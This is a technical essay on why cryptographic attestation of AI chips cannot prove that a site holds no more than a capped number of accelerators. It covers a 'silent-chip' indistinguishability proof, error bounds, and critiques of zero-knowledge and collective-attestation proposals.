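# Why cryptographic attestation cannot certify the absence of non-participating AI hardware

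## What attestation certifies and what a claim of absence says

In remote attestation, a computing device signs a statement of its identity and configuration with a key held in its hardware, so that a distant party can check the statement. A bank can use it to decide which machines may connect to its systems, and a cloud company can use it to show customers that a rented server runs the right software. NVIDIA has built remote attestation into its data-center graphics processors (GPUs) since the Hopper generation, which includes the widely used H100. Data-center GPUs are the most common accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models.

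This has interested people who work on limits to AI development, such as a treaty or law that caps the number of accelerators at a site. Under such a cap, the site's operator (the prover, in cryptographic terms) must claim something like "this site holds no more than 10,000 AI accelerators", and a verifier must decide whether to believe it. This is a claim of absence because it denies that any accelerators beyond the declared ones exist within some scope. Attestation can supply very good evidence about the declared chips, but whether it can supply any about the others is a separate question.

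### One attestation, step by step

*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), published by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, describes the general scheme. A device has a unique built-in key pair and a certificate in which its vendor vouches for the key. The device uses the private key to sign claims about itself. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the verifier compares the claims with a policy.

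NVIDIA publishes few details of its attestation process. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of it for the H100 by intercepting exchanges between NVIDIA's software and the chip. The process begins in the factory, where NVIDIA burns a secret "device identity key" into fuses on the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.

Each time the GPU starts, it runs code from read-only memory that loads and authenticates the next layer of firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip). During startup, the chip also takes measurements, which are cryptographic hashes, or short fingerprints, of code and settings. A hash changes if the original does. The chip combines its fused secret with certain firmware measurements to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, and signs the new public key with the identity key.

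The verifier challenges the GPU by sending a nonce, an unpredictable number chosen for this one occasion. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the GPU puts the nonce into its report and signs the whole report with the attestation key. Without the nonce, an operator could record one good report and replay it for years. An H100 report contains 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions.

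The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own stored copy of the root certificate because a tampered driver might supply a false one. It checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain, then checks the signature on the report and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. It then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware and compares the measurements with them one by one, failing the GPU if any measurement doesn't match.

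### What a valid report establishes

If every check passes, the verifier can conclude only that a holder of this key reported this configuration after this challenge.

An attestation signature proves possession of a key, and linking that key to a particular chip requires a further premise. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that anyone with access to a chip's key, or with the power to certify new keys, could in principle produce valid reports for any configuration without having the chip. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, Internet Engineering Task Force), the standard description of attestation, notes the same weakness. An attacker who compromises the factory process that installs the keys can forge evidence.

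The other way to obtain a key is to physically attack the finished chip. Gu and colleagues place sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe its internal wiring, outside the threat model for NVIDIA's system, and add that an attempt would probably ruin the silicon. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI laboratories, also note that commercial threat models for accelerators exclude physical attacks. This exclusion is sensible for a cloud customer worried about a snooping administrator, but much less so when the suspect owns the building and has months alone with the hardware. The claim that a key has never left its chip is therefore a physical assumption, meaning a premise about matter, space or time that cannot be proved from the messages alone.

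The second part, the reported configuration, covers only the components that the maker chose to measure. The values may also be old because, as Birkholz and colleagues warn, a device can generate them at boot and sign them much later. The last part, "after this challenge", sets the earliest time the device could have signed the report. It doesn't cover anything that happens after signing, so the report would still be valid if a technician pulled the card from its rack a second after it answered.

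Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 results that the company's attestation software can return for a GPU. Most record whether a certificate, signature or reference file passed its check. The rest include the hardware model, a unique identifier, the driver version, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off. None gives the GPU's location, as Alpay and Alpay (2026) also note in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, and none counts the other GPUs in the building. The closest is an optional list of the GPU's links to NVSwitches, the switches that join GPUs into one system. That list gives no evidence of a GPU that isn't connected to any of those switches.

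### "At least" and "at most"

Reports do add up. If 10,000 different keys answer, and each key sits in its own chip, then at least 10,000 chips exist. (Whether they are all on the site is a further question, which belongs with the guarantees of a sealed perimeter.) Write *d* for the number of distinct keys that answered and *n* for the true number of chips. Attestation gives

$$n \geq d,$$

while the operator's claim, with its limit *N*, is

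$$n \leq N.$$

The two inequalities point in opposite directions, and setting *N* equal to *d* does not turn one into the other.

Take a site whose operator declares 10,000 accelerators and hands over a network address for each. The verifier sends 10,000 challenges and receives 10,000 valid reports under 10,000 different keys. Perhaps the site holds exactly 10,000 chips. Perhaps it holds 10,400, and the other 400 are in a locked hall on a separate network, busy training a model. Those 400 are non-participating chips: they send nothing and answer nothing in the protocol, whether because nobody registered them, because they are disconnected or because the operator keeps them silent. The verifier receives the same messages either way. In the second case nobody has broken a cipher, stolen a key or forged a signature. The operator has simply left something out. (The next section turns this example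 into a general proof about exchanges of messages.)

Repeating the exercise every day would only confirm the lower limit again. If the operator connected 300 of the hidden chips, the verifier could raise that limit to 10,300 but would still have no upper limit.

Four percent of a site's computing capacity can be significant. Gloria Z makes a rough calculation for a site of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If the operator diverts 1% of the capacity, that share performs 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 100 days, which reaches the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On the same assumptions, 400 hidden chips would reach that threshold in about 29 days.

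Attestation works so well elsewhere largely because the device's owner usually needs something from the verifier. The bank's system refuses to deal with a machine that it cannot check. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a GPU that releases the keys for a protected session only after its attestation succeeds. The Trusted Computing Group calls the verifier's power to grant or withhold privileges essential. A device that doesn't respond to such a verifier gets nothing. Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020) report in *Remote Attestation*, a literature review, that most protocols assume a device is compromised if it fails to respond. But that rule requires a list of the devices that should respond. An operator with 400 chips that aren't on the list doesn't ask the verifier for anything on their behalf, so it loses nothing when they don't respond.

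Attestation suits governance claims of the "at least" kind. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for security devices attached to AI chips, describes a data-center operator who wants to prove that all the chips bought for a facility are still networked together there and that nobody has diverted any. If a supplier sold 10,000 chips and 10,000 still respond as one cluster, that is strong evidence. Commercial inventory tools support the same kind of claim. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service combines an inventory of GPUs with attestation, but it depends on agent software running on each host, and NVIDIA presents its fleet monitoring as opt-in. The service helps owners keep track of their own machines, but it cannot catch an owner who leaves some of them out.

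Researchers on AI verification know about the gap. Gloria Z uses "completeness" for an upper bound on the computing resources, including untracked chips, that are missing from an operator's declarations, and lists it among the problems with no settled design. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that one of its own mechanisms, a review of AI training for forbidden methods, works only on monitored chips and cannot rule out the same research in secret data centers.

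### Wording the claim so that someone can judge it

The claim "This site holds no more than 10,000 AI accelerators" is still too vague to test, because two honest inspectors could walk through the same building and disagree about whether it is true.

People might disagree about what counts as an accelerator. A list of named models is easy to apply but goes out of date, while a performance limit catches new models but requires someone to measure or look up each chip's performance. A careful claim would probably use both. Counting only chips that can attest would be a mistake, because it would leave out hardware that cannot answer a challenge even if its owner wants it to. Alpay and Alpay worked with GPUs of this kind, including an older V100. The claim should also state whether spares and faulty boards count, because an operator can repair a faulty board.

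A claim of absence can be about whether chips are connected or about whether they are present at all. For some purposes connection is what matters. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that users might escape closer scrutiny if they can show that their devices form only small clusters with little bandwidth to the outside. A crate of unplugged GPUs is consistent with a claim about connection until somebody plugs them in. A claim that no such GPUs are present rules out the crate from the start, but the verifier has to search for stored hardware to check it.

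The time a claim covers matters for a similar reason. If it covers only noon on 1 March, an operator can make it true by trucking 400 chips away at eleven and bringing them back at one. A claim about a period needs evidence for the whole period. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accordingly describes the task as first locating the chips at some starting point and then making sure they stay monitored.

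The remaining choice is the place, and here a division drawn by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, is useful. They start from declarations, in which operators report the large AI clusters they own and what they use them for. The verifier must check that the declared uses follow the rules, and also that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared use can take place on declared clusters, as when an operator runs a secret job on known chips. Or it can take place on undeclared clusters, which may sit inside known data centers or stand alone at sites that nobody has reported. (A cluster, in their usage, is the equipment, and a data center is the facility that houses it.)

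Attestation can help with secret jobs on known chips, since the verifier knows which chips to check. A claim of absence at a single site must rule out undeclared clusters inside a known data center, such as the 400 chips in the locked hall. A claim about a whole country must rule out unreported sites as well. Certificates for every known site do not establish a national limit, because their total omits any site the verifier doesn't know about.

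Baker and colleagues also argue that a verification regime is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part, since a rational violator will cheat where detection is least likely. If so, perfecting the checks on the 10,000 known chips does almost nothing to help detect the 400.

Their framework targets a larger scale than this example, thousands of high-end chips running for months, and a hidden group of 400 would fall below its threshold. But small violations can combine, so Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each part of the check at half the overall threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the related worry that several groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. Whoever sets *N* for one site should therefore know how many other sites there are and how much slack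 each has.

With these choices made, the claim might read as follows:

> From 1 March to 31 May, halls A to D and the loading area of this site together never contained more than 10,000 processors that appear on the attached list of models or exceed the attached performance limit. This count includes installed, disconnected, boxed and faulty processors.

This wording is clumsier than the original, but it is clear what would make it false. If the declared chips already number 10,000, one boxed GPU in the loading area on an afternoon in April would be enough, and the verifier would need evidence about the loading area to detect it.

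## The silent-chip test: why messages alone cannot set an upper limit

The boxed GPU in the loading area and the 400 chips in the locked hall give the verifier the same difficulty. Each makes the operator's claim false, and neither changes any message that the verifier receives. That suggests a test for any proposed way of certifying an upper limit:

> Add some accelerators to the site and leave them switched off. What changes in the verifier's view, and why?

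The verifier's view consists of the messages it receives, their arrival times and any sensor readings. If adding a silent chip changes nothing in that view, the protocol cannot support a claim that such chips are absent, however good its cryptography is. Any change would come from a fact about matter, space or time, and the certificate can be no more reliable than that fact.

The test and its proof for AI chips are original here, but the reasoning behind them is decades old. Computer scientists call it an indistinguishability argument and use it to study distributed systems, in which many machines cooperate and each has only partial information. The central step, given in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), is that a process that cannot distinguish two possible worlds returns the same output in both. For AI chips, the nearest earlier statement is probably in *What does it take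 to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs. It points out that a verifier must know which chips an operator owns, and that no secret stockpiles exist, before it can be confident that the operator is reporting on all of them.

### Two sites with the same view

Site A holds *N* accelerators, and all of them participate. Site B holds the same *N* accelerators plus *k* others that stay silent. The claim "at most *N*" is therefore true only of site A. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists possible hiding places for chips, including secret rooms and areas of a declared data center that supposedly contain none. Staff could also move chips during an inspection to places the inspectors have already checked.

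The argument holds even under assumptions that favor the verifier. Suppose that nobody can forge a signature, no key ever leaves its chip, and every measurement is complete and current. The verifier can ask as many questions as it likes, choose each one based on earlier answers, and analyze the results with unlimited computing power. For now, though, it receives only messages from the operator and the operator's equipment.

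The verifier chooses its nonces at random, so two runs of the protocol will differ even at the same site. Comparing one run at site A with one run at site B therefore isn't enough. *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement* (2020) makes the general point that a single execution of a randomized protocol contains no information about probabilities, so sets of executions have to be compared. We write *P<sub>A</sub>* and *P<sub>B</sub>* for the probabilities of the possible views at the two sites, where a view includes the verifier's random choices. The operator of site B does exactly what the operator of site A would do and leaves the extra chips off.

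1. Before the first message, the verifier's view is the same at both sites, and so is the state of the participating equipment.
2. Suppose that after some number of rounds the view and the state of that equipment still have the same joint probabilities at both sites. The verifier chooses its next message from its view alone, so that message has the same probabilities too.
3. The reply depends on the messages so far, the participating equipment and the operator's plan. All of these match, and the extra chips contribute nothing, so the reply and its arrival time have the same probabilities at both sites.
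4. Steps 2 and 3 apply to every further round. By induction, *P<sub>A</sub>* = *P<sub>B</sub>* however long the exchange lasts.
5. Let *R* be the set of views that lead the verifier to reject the claim. The false alarm rate, which is the chance of rejecting a true claim, is α = *P<sub>A</sub>*(*R*).
6. The miss rate, which is the chance of accepting a false claim, is β = 1 − *P<sub>B</sub>*(*R*). By step 4 this equals 1 − *P<sub>A</sub>*(*R*), or 1 − α.

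So α + β = 1 against this operator. Another operator might have a plan that works even better, so against the most capable opponent

$$\alpha + \beta \geq 1.$$

A verifier that wrongly rejects only 1% of honest sites must accept at least 99% of the sites with silent chips. It could do equally well by ignoring the replies and rejecting 1% of sites at random. If it suspected before the test that one such site in ten hides chips, it should still suspect one in ten after accepting a site.

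Cryptographers usually prove a protocol secure by assuming that some calculation, such as factoring very large numbers, is too hard for an attacker. No such assumption helps here because site B's operator never attempts a hard calculation. It has to lie only if the verifier asks whether there are other chips, and then it sends the same "no" that site A's operator sends truthfully. A severe penalty for lying may deter some operators, but the verifier cannot tell from the answer whether the penalty worked.

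Operators also make mistakes. One might connect a hidden server to the wrong network, and its GPUs would then show up in the protocol. A verifier may well catch careless cheats this way, but it would be rash to issue a certificate on the assumption that every cheat is careless.

*Polynomial Anonymous Dynamic Distributed Computing without a Unique Leader* (2021) gives a similar proof that no algorithm can count the nodes in some networks. The nodes have no names, except for a few distinguished nodes that follow different instructions. The proof constructs two networks, one twice the size of the other, in which the distinguished nodes receive the same history of messages. An algorithm would therefore report the same total for both networks, and at least one total would be wrong. This result applies when the algorithm is not given the number of distinguished nodes, so here too the missing fact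 must come from outside the messages. Unlike a silent chip, every node in these networks sends messages, and counting fails because the messages look alike. Attestation keys would solve that problem, but they would not help detect a chip that sends no messages.

### More hardware can imitate less

Instead of keeping the extra chips silent, an operator could use them to help pass a test of speed or capacity. The test still can't set an upper limit, because an operator with more hardware can always act like one with less.

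Take any test, and let *p*(*n*) be the best chance that an operator with *n* chips has of passing it. Whatever plan gives an operator with *N* chips its best chance is also open to an operator with *N* + *k* chips, who can follow the same plan and leave *k* of them off. Therefore

$$p(N+k) \geq p(N).$$

To certify "at most *N*", a test would need a high *p*(*N*), so that honest sites pass, and a low *p*(*N* + *k*), so that oversized sites fail. The inequality rules out any test with both properties. To certify "at least *N*", a test needs a high *p*(*N*) and a low *p*(*N* − 1), and nothing prevents that.

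Suppose the verifier sets a calculation that would keep 10,000 chips busy for exactly one hour. A site that returns the right answer in an hour has at least 10,000 chips' worth of computing power. A site with 10,400 chips could finish in under 58 minutes, but its operator can wait before sending the answer, or run the calculation on 10,000 chips and use the other 400 for something else. Similarly, someone who lifts 100 kilograms has shown that they can lift at least that much, but if they then fail to lift 120, they may be pretending.

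The usual performance tests, such as proofs of work and memory challenges, are all open to this imitation. They can provide good evidence against an operator who overstates its computing capacity, but an operator under a cap wants to understate it, and can do so by deliberately failing a test or responding slowly.

### When extra chips leave a trace

Extra chips sometimes affect what a verifier observes, for example by drawing power through a meter or appearing on a camera. The evidence then has some value, and the same reasoning shows how much.

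The right measure is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, define it as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_A, P_B) = \sup_E \, |P_A(E) - P_B(E)|.$$

The symbol "sup" means the largest gap, or the value the gaps approach if none is largest. An event here is any set of views, such as all those in which the power meter reads above 12 megawatts. The distance is 0 if each view is as likely at one site as at the other, and 1 if no view could come from both.

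Rejection is itself an event, the set *R*. The gap between its two probabilities cannot exceed the largest gap, so

$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - \big[P_B(R) - P_A(R)\big] \geq 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_A, P_B).$$

When the distance is 0, the bound reduces to the result for silent chips. The bound is also exact. Tulsiani (2025) proves in *Information and Coding Theory* that a verifier can reach it by rejecting whenever the view is at least as likely at site B as at site A. To apply this rule, the verifier must know both sets of probabilities, which in practice it can only estimate.

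If one look at the site, such as one day's meter readings, gives a distance of 0.2, the two error rates must sum to at least 0.8. Avital and colleagues convert the same distance into a chance of naming the right site. If the two sites are equally likely beforehand, that chance is at most (1 + distance)/2, which here is 60%, not much better than the 50% from tossing a coin.

Better software cannot increase the distance. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) states the data processing inequality, the general rule that no processing of the data, random or otherwise, moves two distributions further apart. A verifier that feeds weak evidence to a very capable AI model may get closer to the best decision the evidence allows, but cannot do better than that. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), any test will sometimes make one of the two errors unless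 the two distributions have essentially no outcomes in common.

The verifier can, however, look again. For two independent looks with distances *a* and *b*, Kontorovich gives the combined distance as at most *a* + *b* − *ab*. Two looks at 0.2 therefore reach at most 0.36, which leaves an error sum of at least 0.64, or 0.8 squared. The pattern continues, and *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary* (2021) uses it in the general form

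$$1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_A^n, P_B^n) \geq \big(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_A, P_B)\big)^n,$$

where *n* is the number of independent looks and the raised *n* marks the probabilities for all of them together. After 20 looks at a distance of 0.2, the error sum must be at least 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.012.

That is the best case, and whether the verifier comes close to it depends on the kind of noise in the evidence. For example, two alarms could each have a distance of 0.2 per look. The first never sounds at an honest site and sounds on 20% of looks at a site with hidden chips. The second, noisier alarm sounds on 40% of looks at an honest site and 60% of looks at a site with hidden chips. With the best decision rule for each, the error sums are as follows.

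| Independent looks | Alarm that never sounds at honest sites | Alarm that sounds 40% or 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.37 |

The noisy alarm would need more than 150 looks to match what the clean one achieves in 20. The contrast is wider in Kontorovich's own example, where 100 looks at a distance of 0.01 each give a combined distance of about 0.63 for an alarm of the clean kind, but at most 0.1 for one with symmetric noise. Avital and colleagues note that the individual distances cannot determine the combined one, even approximately. For *n* looks at distance δ, the distances only show that the combined distance lies between √*n* × δ and *n* × δ, up to constant factors and with a ceiling of 1. So a verifier that relies on repeated looks has to know what kinds of errors its instruments make, as well as how often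 they make them.

The looks must also be independent. Suppose the distance is 0.2 because the hidden hall has a one-in-five chance of being on the metered circuit. The first reading will reveal the hall if it is on that circuit, and otherwise the next 19 will miss it too. The error sum therefore stays at 0.8 after all 20 readings. If each look has a distance of 0, as with daily attestation of the declared chips, the combined distance stays at 0 however many looks there are.

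The bound is perhaps most useful in reverse, for working out how many looks a verifier needs given the error rates it will tolerate. A verifier that will tolerate a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5% needs a total distance of at least 0.94. If each look has a distance of 0.2, it needs at least 13 looks, even if the looks are independent and the alarm is clean.

Messages from the declared equipment contribute nothing to that distance, so all of it has to come from something physical. A physical assumption in this sort of certificate is therefore a claim that extra chips would change the view enough to produce that distance. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing a data center's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips, to build confidence that there are no others. This assumes that undeclared chips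 would be running, that their electricity would pass through the meter, and that the draw of 400 of them would stand out from the ordinary variation in the draw of 10,000. Each of these assumptions may be true at a given site, but the boxed GPU in the loading area isn't running, so the meter gives no evidence about it.

### The premises and how they can fail

An impossibility proof is only as strong as its premises, and a working certificate has to break at least one of them.

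The proof assumes that site B could exist. If the verifier already knew where every accelerator in the world was, it could rule out site B without sending a message. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* therefore calls for a directory of who owns each chip. Baker and colleagues propose a related check for undeclared clusters, in which the verifier tracks random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. They propose network taps, which record samples of the traffic inside a cluster, for clusters the verifier already knows about. The silent-chip test supports that division, because a tap provides no information about hardware it isn't attached to.

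It also assumes that the operator can keep the extra chips silent. That assumption would fail for a chip that broadcast its presence by radio, using a transmitter that its owner could not remove or shield. Gloria Z mentions putting GPS trackers on all GPUs, though not as a serious solution. The trackers would have to keep working for months while the owner could tamper with them or block their signals in a metal-lined room, and someone would have to make sure that every chip had one.

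The declared equipment must behave the same way at both sites. That is easy to arrange when the extra chips are off. When they are running, they may compete with the declared chips for power, cooling or network capacity, which may make the declared chips slow down or run hotter. It can therefore be easier to check claims about what a site is doing than about what it contains.

Finally, the proof assumes that everything in the view comes from the operator or from equipment under the operator's control. An employee who phones the verifier about a locked hall violates this assumption with an ordinary message. The call is valuable because the employee has seen the hall and would be much less likely to call if it were empty. A verifier that relies on such calls makes the physical assumption that somebody with access would notice the chips and dare to report them. Trusted sensors also violate the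 proof's assumption, provided the operator cannot choose what they record.

### Is the argument trivial?

One could object that this is obvious, since a roll call doesn't find people who keep quiet, and that saying so doesn't require total variation distance.

Short impossibility proofs like this one have a good record in distributed computing. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), a retrospective on the work of the computer scientist Nancy Lynch, counts hundreds of impossibility results in the field and explains that they are possible because machines lack global knowledge. Engineers can use such results to rule out improvements that cannot help, and the silent-chip argument rules out some that look promising.

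Gloria Z considers requiring every chip in a data center to attest that it is running approved code, and suggests that this might give completeness within that facility. But she shows that the rule falls short even for known chips, because an attestation covers only one deployment, and the software that manages the machine could start a second, unmonitored one beside it. For unknown chips, the rule fails at an earlier step, because the verifier can apply it only to the chips on its list.

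Random sampling from a list of declared chips also cannot set an upper limit on undeclared ones. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verifying AI agreements between rival states, calculates that if 3,000 random checks all come back clean, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the items are bad. This is correct for the population the verifier samples from. But at the site with 10,000 declared chips and 400 hidden ones, nearly 4% of the chips are undeclared, and no sample from the declared list will include any of them.

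The argument also rules out using extra rounds, longer records, stronger signatures or faster puzzles to set an upper limit. It applies to zero-knowledge proofs and mutual attestation too, whenever they add nothing physical to the view. It does not rule out using any of these in a larger system, where a seal or a camera may need good signatures to be useful.

Designers of verification systems mostly know the limits of their guarantees. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) aims to show only that no undeclared work ran on a particular declared cluster. When a reader objected that the proposal in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* fails if an operator can build data centers unknown to the verifier, the author agreed and called the problem very important, but treated it as out of scope. These limits are reasonable for an engineering proposal. The danger is that an official will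 read "no undeclared workloads on this cluster" and report "no undeclared chips at this site". The silent-chip test is simple enough for that official to use to catch the mistake.

### The reverse problem: too many identities

The best-known result on counting distant parties concerns the opposite kind of cheating, in which one machine poses as several. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers share storage or calculation. Such a network might keep copies of a file on several machines in case one is faulty or hostile. If one machine poses as several, all the copies may end up on it. Douceur called this a Sybil attack and showed that it is always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under conditions that large networks cannot realistically meet.

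Douceur's model also makes the defender's task easier, since every message is sure to arrive and the participants can use public-key cryptography. With no authority to consult, the only direct way for two parties to prove that they are distinct is to do something that one alone could not, such as solving two puzzles in the time that one machine needs for one. Douceur's first lemma shows that a machine with *g* times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can present *g* identities, because *g* weak participants could do so with the same resources. The inequality *p*(*N* + *k*) ≥ *p*(*N*) holds for the same reason, since more hardware can do whatever less hardware can. His second lemma adds that the checks must be simultaneous, as otherwise one machine can pass them one after another under any number of names.

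A Sybil attack involves more identities than machines, so counting identities overstates the number of machines. The site with the locked hall has the opposite problem, because some of its machines present no identity to count. Douceur's remedy for Sybil attacks is a trusted authority that certifies identities, and one of his examples is a platform that ties machines to keys embedded in their hardware. NVIDIA's factory keys likewise prevent one accelerator from being counted as two, but certifying the chips that participate does not help to count those that don't.

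More recent work on Sybil attacks also addresses attackers who create too many identities. In *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) study which resources make an attacker's cost grow in proportion to the influence it gains. They prove that divisible, reusable and transferable resources, such as computing power or money, cannot do this under any protocol, because the attacker can spread one stock over many identities and use it again later. They also describe resources that would keep the cost proportional, which each participant must receive through its own channel and cannot save or transfer. A network could use that result to make every additional identity expensive. But an operator under a cap doesn't want additional identities, and raising the cost of registering a chip only increases what the operator saves by leaving it off the list.

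## Checking proposals that add more cryptography

If an operator leaves 400 chips off the list of declared chips, no check that starts from the list will detect them. Several proposals still start from the list but add cryptography: proofs about the list itself, proofs about the work its chips have done, combined reports from all of them, and rules about which chips may exchange data. A proposal can set an upper limit on the number of chips the operator has only if adding the switched-off chips from the silent-chip test changes the result of at least one step.

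### A zero-knowledge proof about the inventory

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a precisely stated mathematical claim about hidden data is true, and reveals nothing else about the data. It would suit an operator who accepts a cap but doesn't want to hand over serial numbers or reveal which models it owns. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the list without revealing it, like a sealed envelope. It then proves a statement such as this one:

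> The committed list has at most *N* entries. No two entries share a key, and each entry has a certificate from the maker and a validly signed report that contains today's nonce.

Write *C* for the commitment, *L* for the list and *r* for the random value that hides the list inside the commitment. In symbols the operator proves that

$$\exists\, L, r:\quad C = \mathrm{Com}(L; r),\quad |L| \leq N,\quad \mathrm{Valid}(L),$$

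where Valid(*L*) stands for the checks on keys, certificates and reports. Anyone holding *L* and *r* could run a program that checks every part of this. Such proofs require a statement of that kind. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, describe the general form as a relation between public data and a private "witness" that a computer can check efficiently.

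Now try to add that the list is complete. Let *S* be the set of accelerators in halls A to D and the loading area. The missing line is

$$\text{for every } x \in S:\quad \mathrm{key}(x) \in L.$$

The program can't check this condition directly, because *S* is a set of objects in a building and somebody has to write it down as data first. If the operator writes it down, the operator can submit *L* a second time and will then have proved only that *L* contains everything in *L*. The condition also can't be checked for older GPUs that can't attest, because they have no key to look up.

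Cryptographers call a proof system sound if a cheating prover has almost no chance of proving a false statement. Soundness doesn't help here, because the operator with the locked hall proves that its committed list has 10,000 valid entries, which is true.

If anything, the zero-knowledge property makes the 400 chips harder to detect. It requires that someone who knows only the public statement could produce a transcript that no efficient observer can distinguish from a real one. The public statement is the same with or without the chips, so a transcript that carried usable information about them would violate the property.

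A second list from someone other than the operator would make the proof much more useful. If manufacturers committed to a list of the chips they have delivered to the site, the operator could prove, without publishing either list, that its own includes all of those chips. The remaining doubt would be whether the manufacturers' list is complete.

### Proofs of training and inference

Other zero-knowledge proofs concern what chips have computed. A proof of inference shows that a fixed set of model weights produced a given output from a given input. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that one system took about an hour to produce such a proof for GPT-2, with 81 million parameters, and that a later one took under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. An operator with a locked hall wouldn't offer proofs for the outputs produced there.

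Their own proposal covers pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large dataset. Before the run, the operator publishes hashes that fix the training procedure, the data and the initial weights. During the run, the operator's GPUs hash intermediate results and link the hashes into a chain. The auditor has already committed to a secret random seed and reveals it only when the operator can no longer alter the chain. The seed selects some steps, which the operator must rerun and prove consistent with the chain. If 1% of all steps are wrong, an audit of 1,000 steps has about a 0.004% chance of missing them all. The same audit would miss a single wrong step in a run of a million steps 99.9% of the time.

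The estimated overhead for the operator is 2–10% of the training budget for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of that generation. If it works, this would be a large improvement over earlier methods, for which Baker and colleagues reported an overhead of about 500,000 times.

The proof can even include an upper limit. Let *f<sub>t</sub>* be the number of operations in step *t*. Each step proof then updates a running total and checks it against a maximum:

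$$F_t = F_{t-1} + f_t, \qquad F_t \leq F_{\max}.$$

This method is cryptographic and establishes "at most", but only for the operations in one committed run, so it is not a counterexample to the silent-chip argument. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give ways to catch an operator who understates its computing by training a larger model, using more data or taking more steps than it declared. All of these change the declared run, but a second run in the locked hall adds no step to the chain and leaves the total unchanged.

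Hidden chips could also contribute to the declared run without appearing in its total. The main security theorem does not establish where the initial weights came from, so an operator could train a model in the locked hall for months and submit the result as the declared run's initial weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a similar problem, in which an operator hides extra computation in inputs presented as training data. Text generated by a model in the locked hall would be one example. The report describes such problems as likely solvable, but any solution would have to trace the inputs back to chips outside the proof.

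Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combine cryptography with an auditor-owned network tap on the links between servers. They note that if nobody independent watches the run, the trainer produces all the commitments and could fabricate a consistent set for a computation that never took place. A weaker version replaces the tap with a network card that has attested firmware. The tap doesn't cover traffic between GPUs inside one server or on a separate network in a locked hall, and training across several data centers remains an open problem.

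The most ambitious proposal of this kind is compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a developer could prove a negative, such as "we have not trained a model above this threshold", by accounting for everything its data centers did. Secure processors attached to the chips would issue signed receipts for each piece of work and for idle time. If the receipts add up to the data centers' total capacity and none belongs to a forbidden run, the data centers had no capacity left for such a run.

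The logic is sound and could rule out secret jobs on known chips, but the result depends on the figure for total capacity. With 10,000 declared chips each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the capacity from 1 March to 31 May is about 7.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Receipts from those chips can match that figure exactly while the 400 undeclared chips perform another 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. To detect the extra operations, the verifier would need a capacity figure that included the undeclared chips, and anyone with that figure would already know how many chips there were.

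### Collective attestation

Collective attestation lets a verifier check a large group of devices without querying each one separately. Researchers developed it for swarms of cheap hardware such as sensors and factory controllers. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 of these protocols. In a typical one, a request spreads through the network, each device measures its own software and authenticates the result, and other devices combine the results on the way back to the verifier.

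SEDA, the earliest protocol in the review, arranges the devices in a tree. Parents check their children and report upward how many devices were checked and how many passed. The verifier already has the total number of devices, *s*. It accepts if both numbers equal *s* − 1 and the device at the top of the tree also passes. For a site with 10,000 declared chips, both numbers must be 9,999, and another 400 chips outside the tree would not change them. Since SEDA takes the total as an input, its result can't be evidence that the total is correct.

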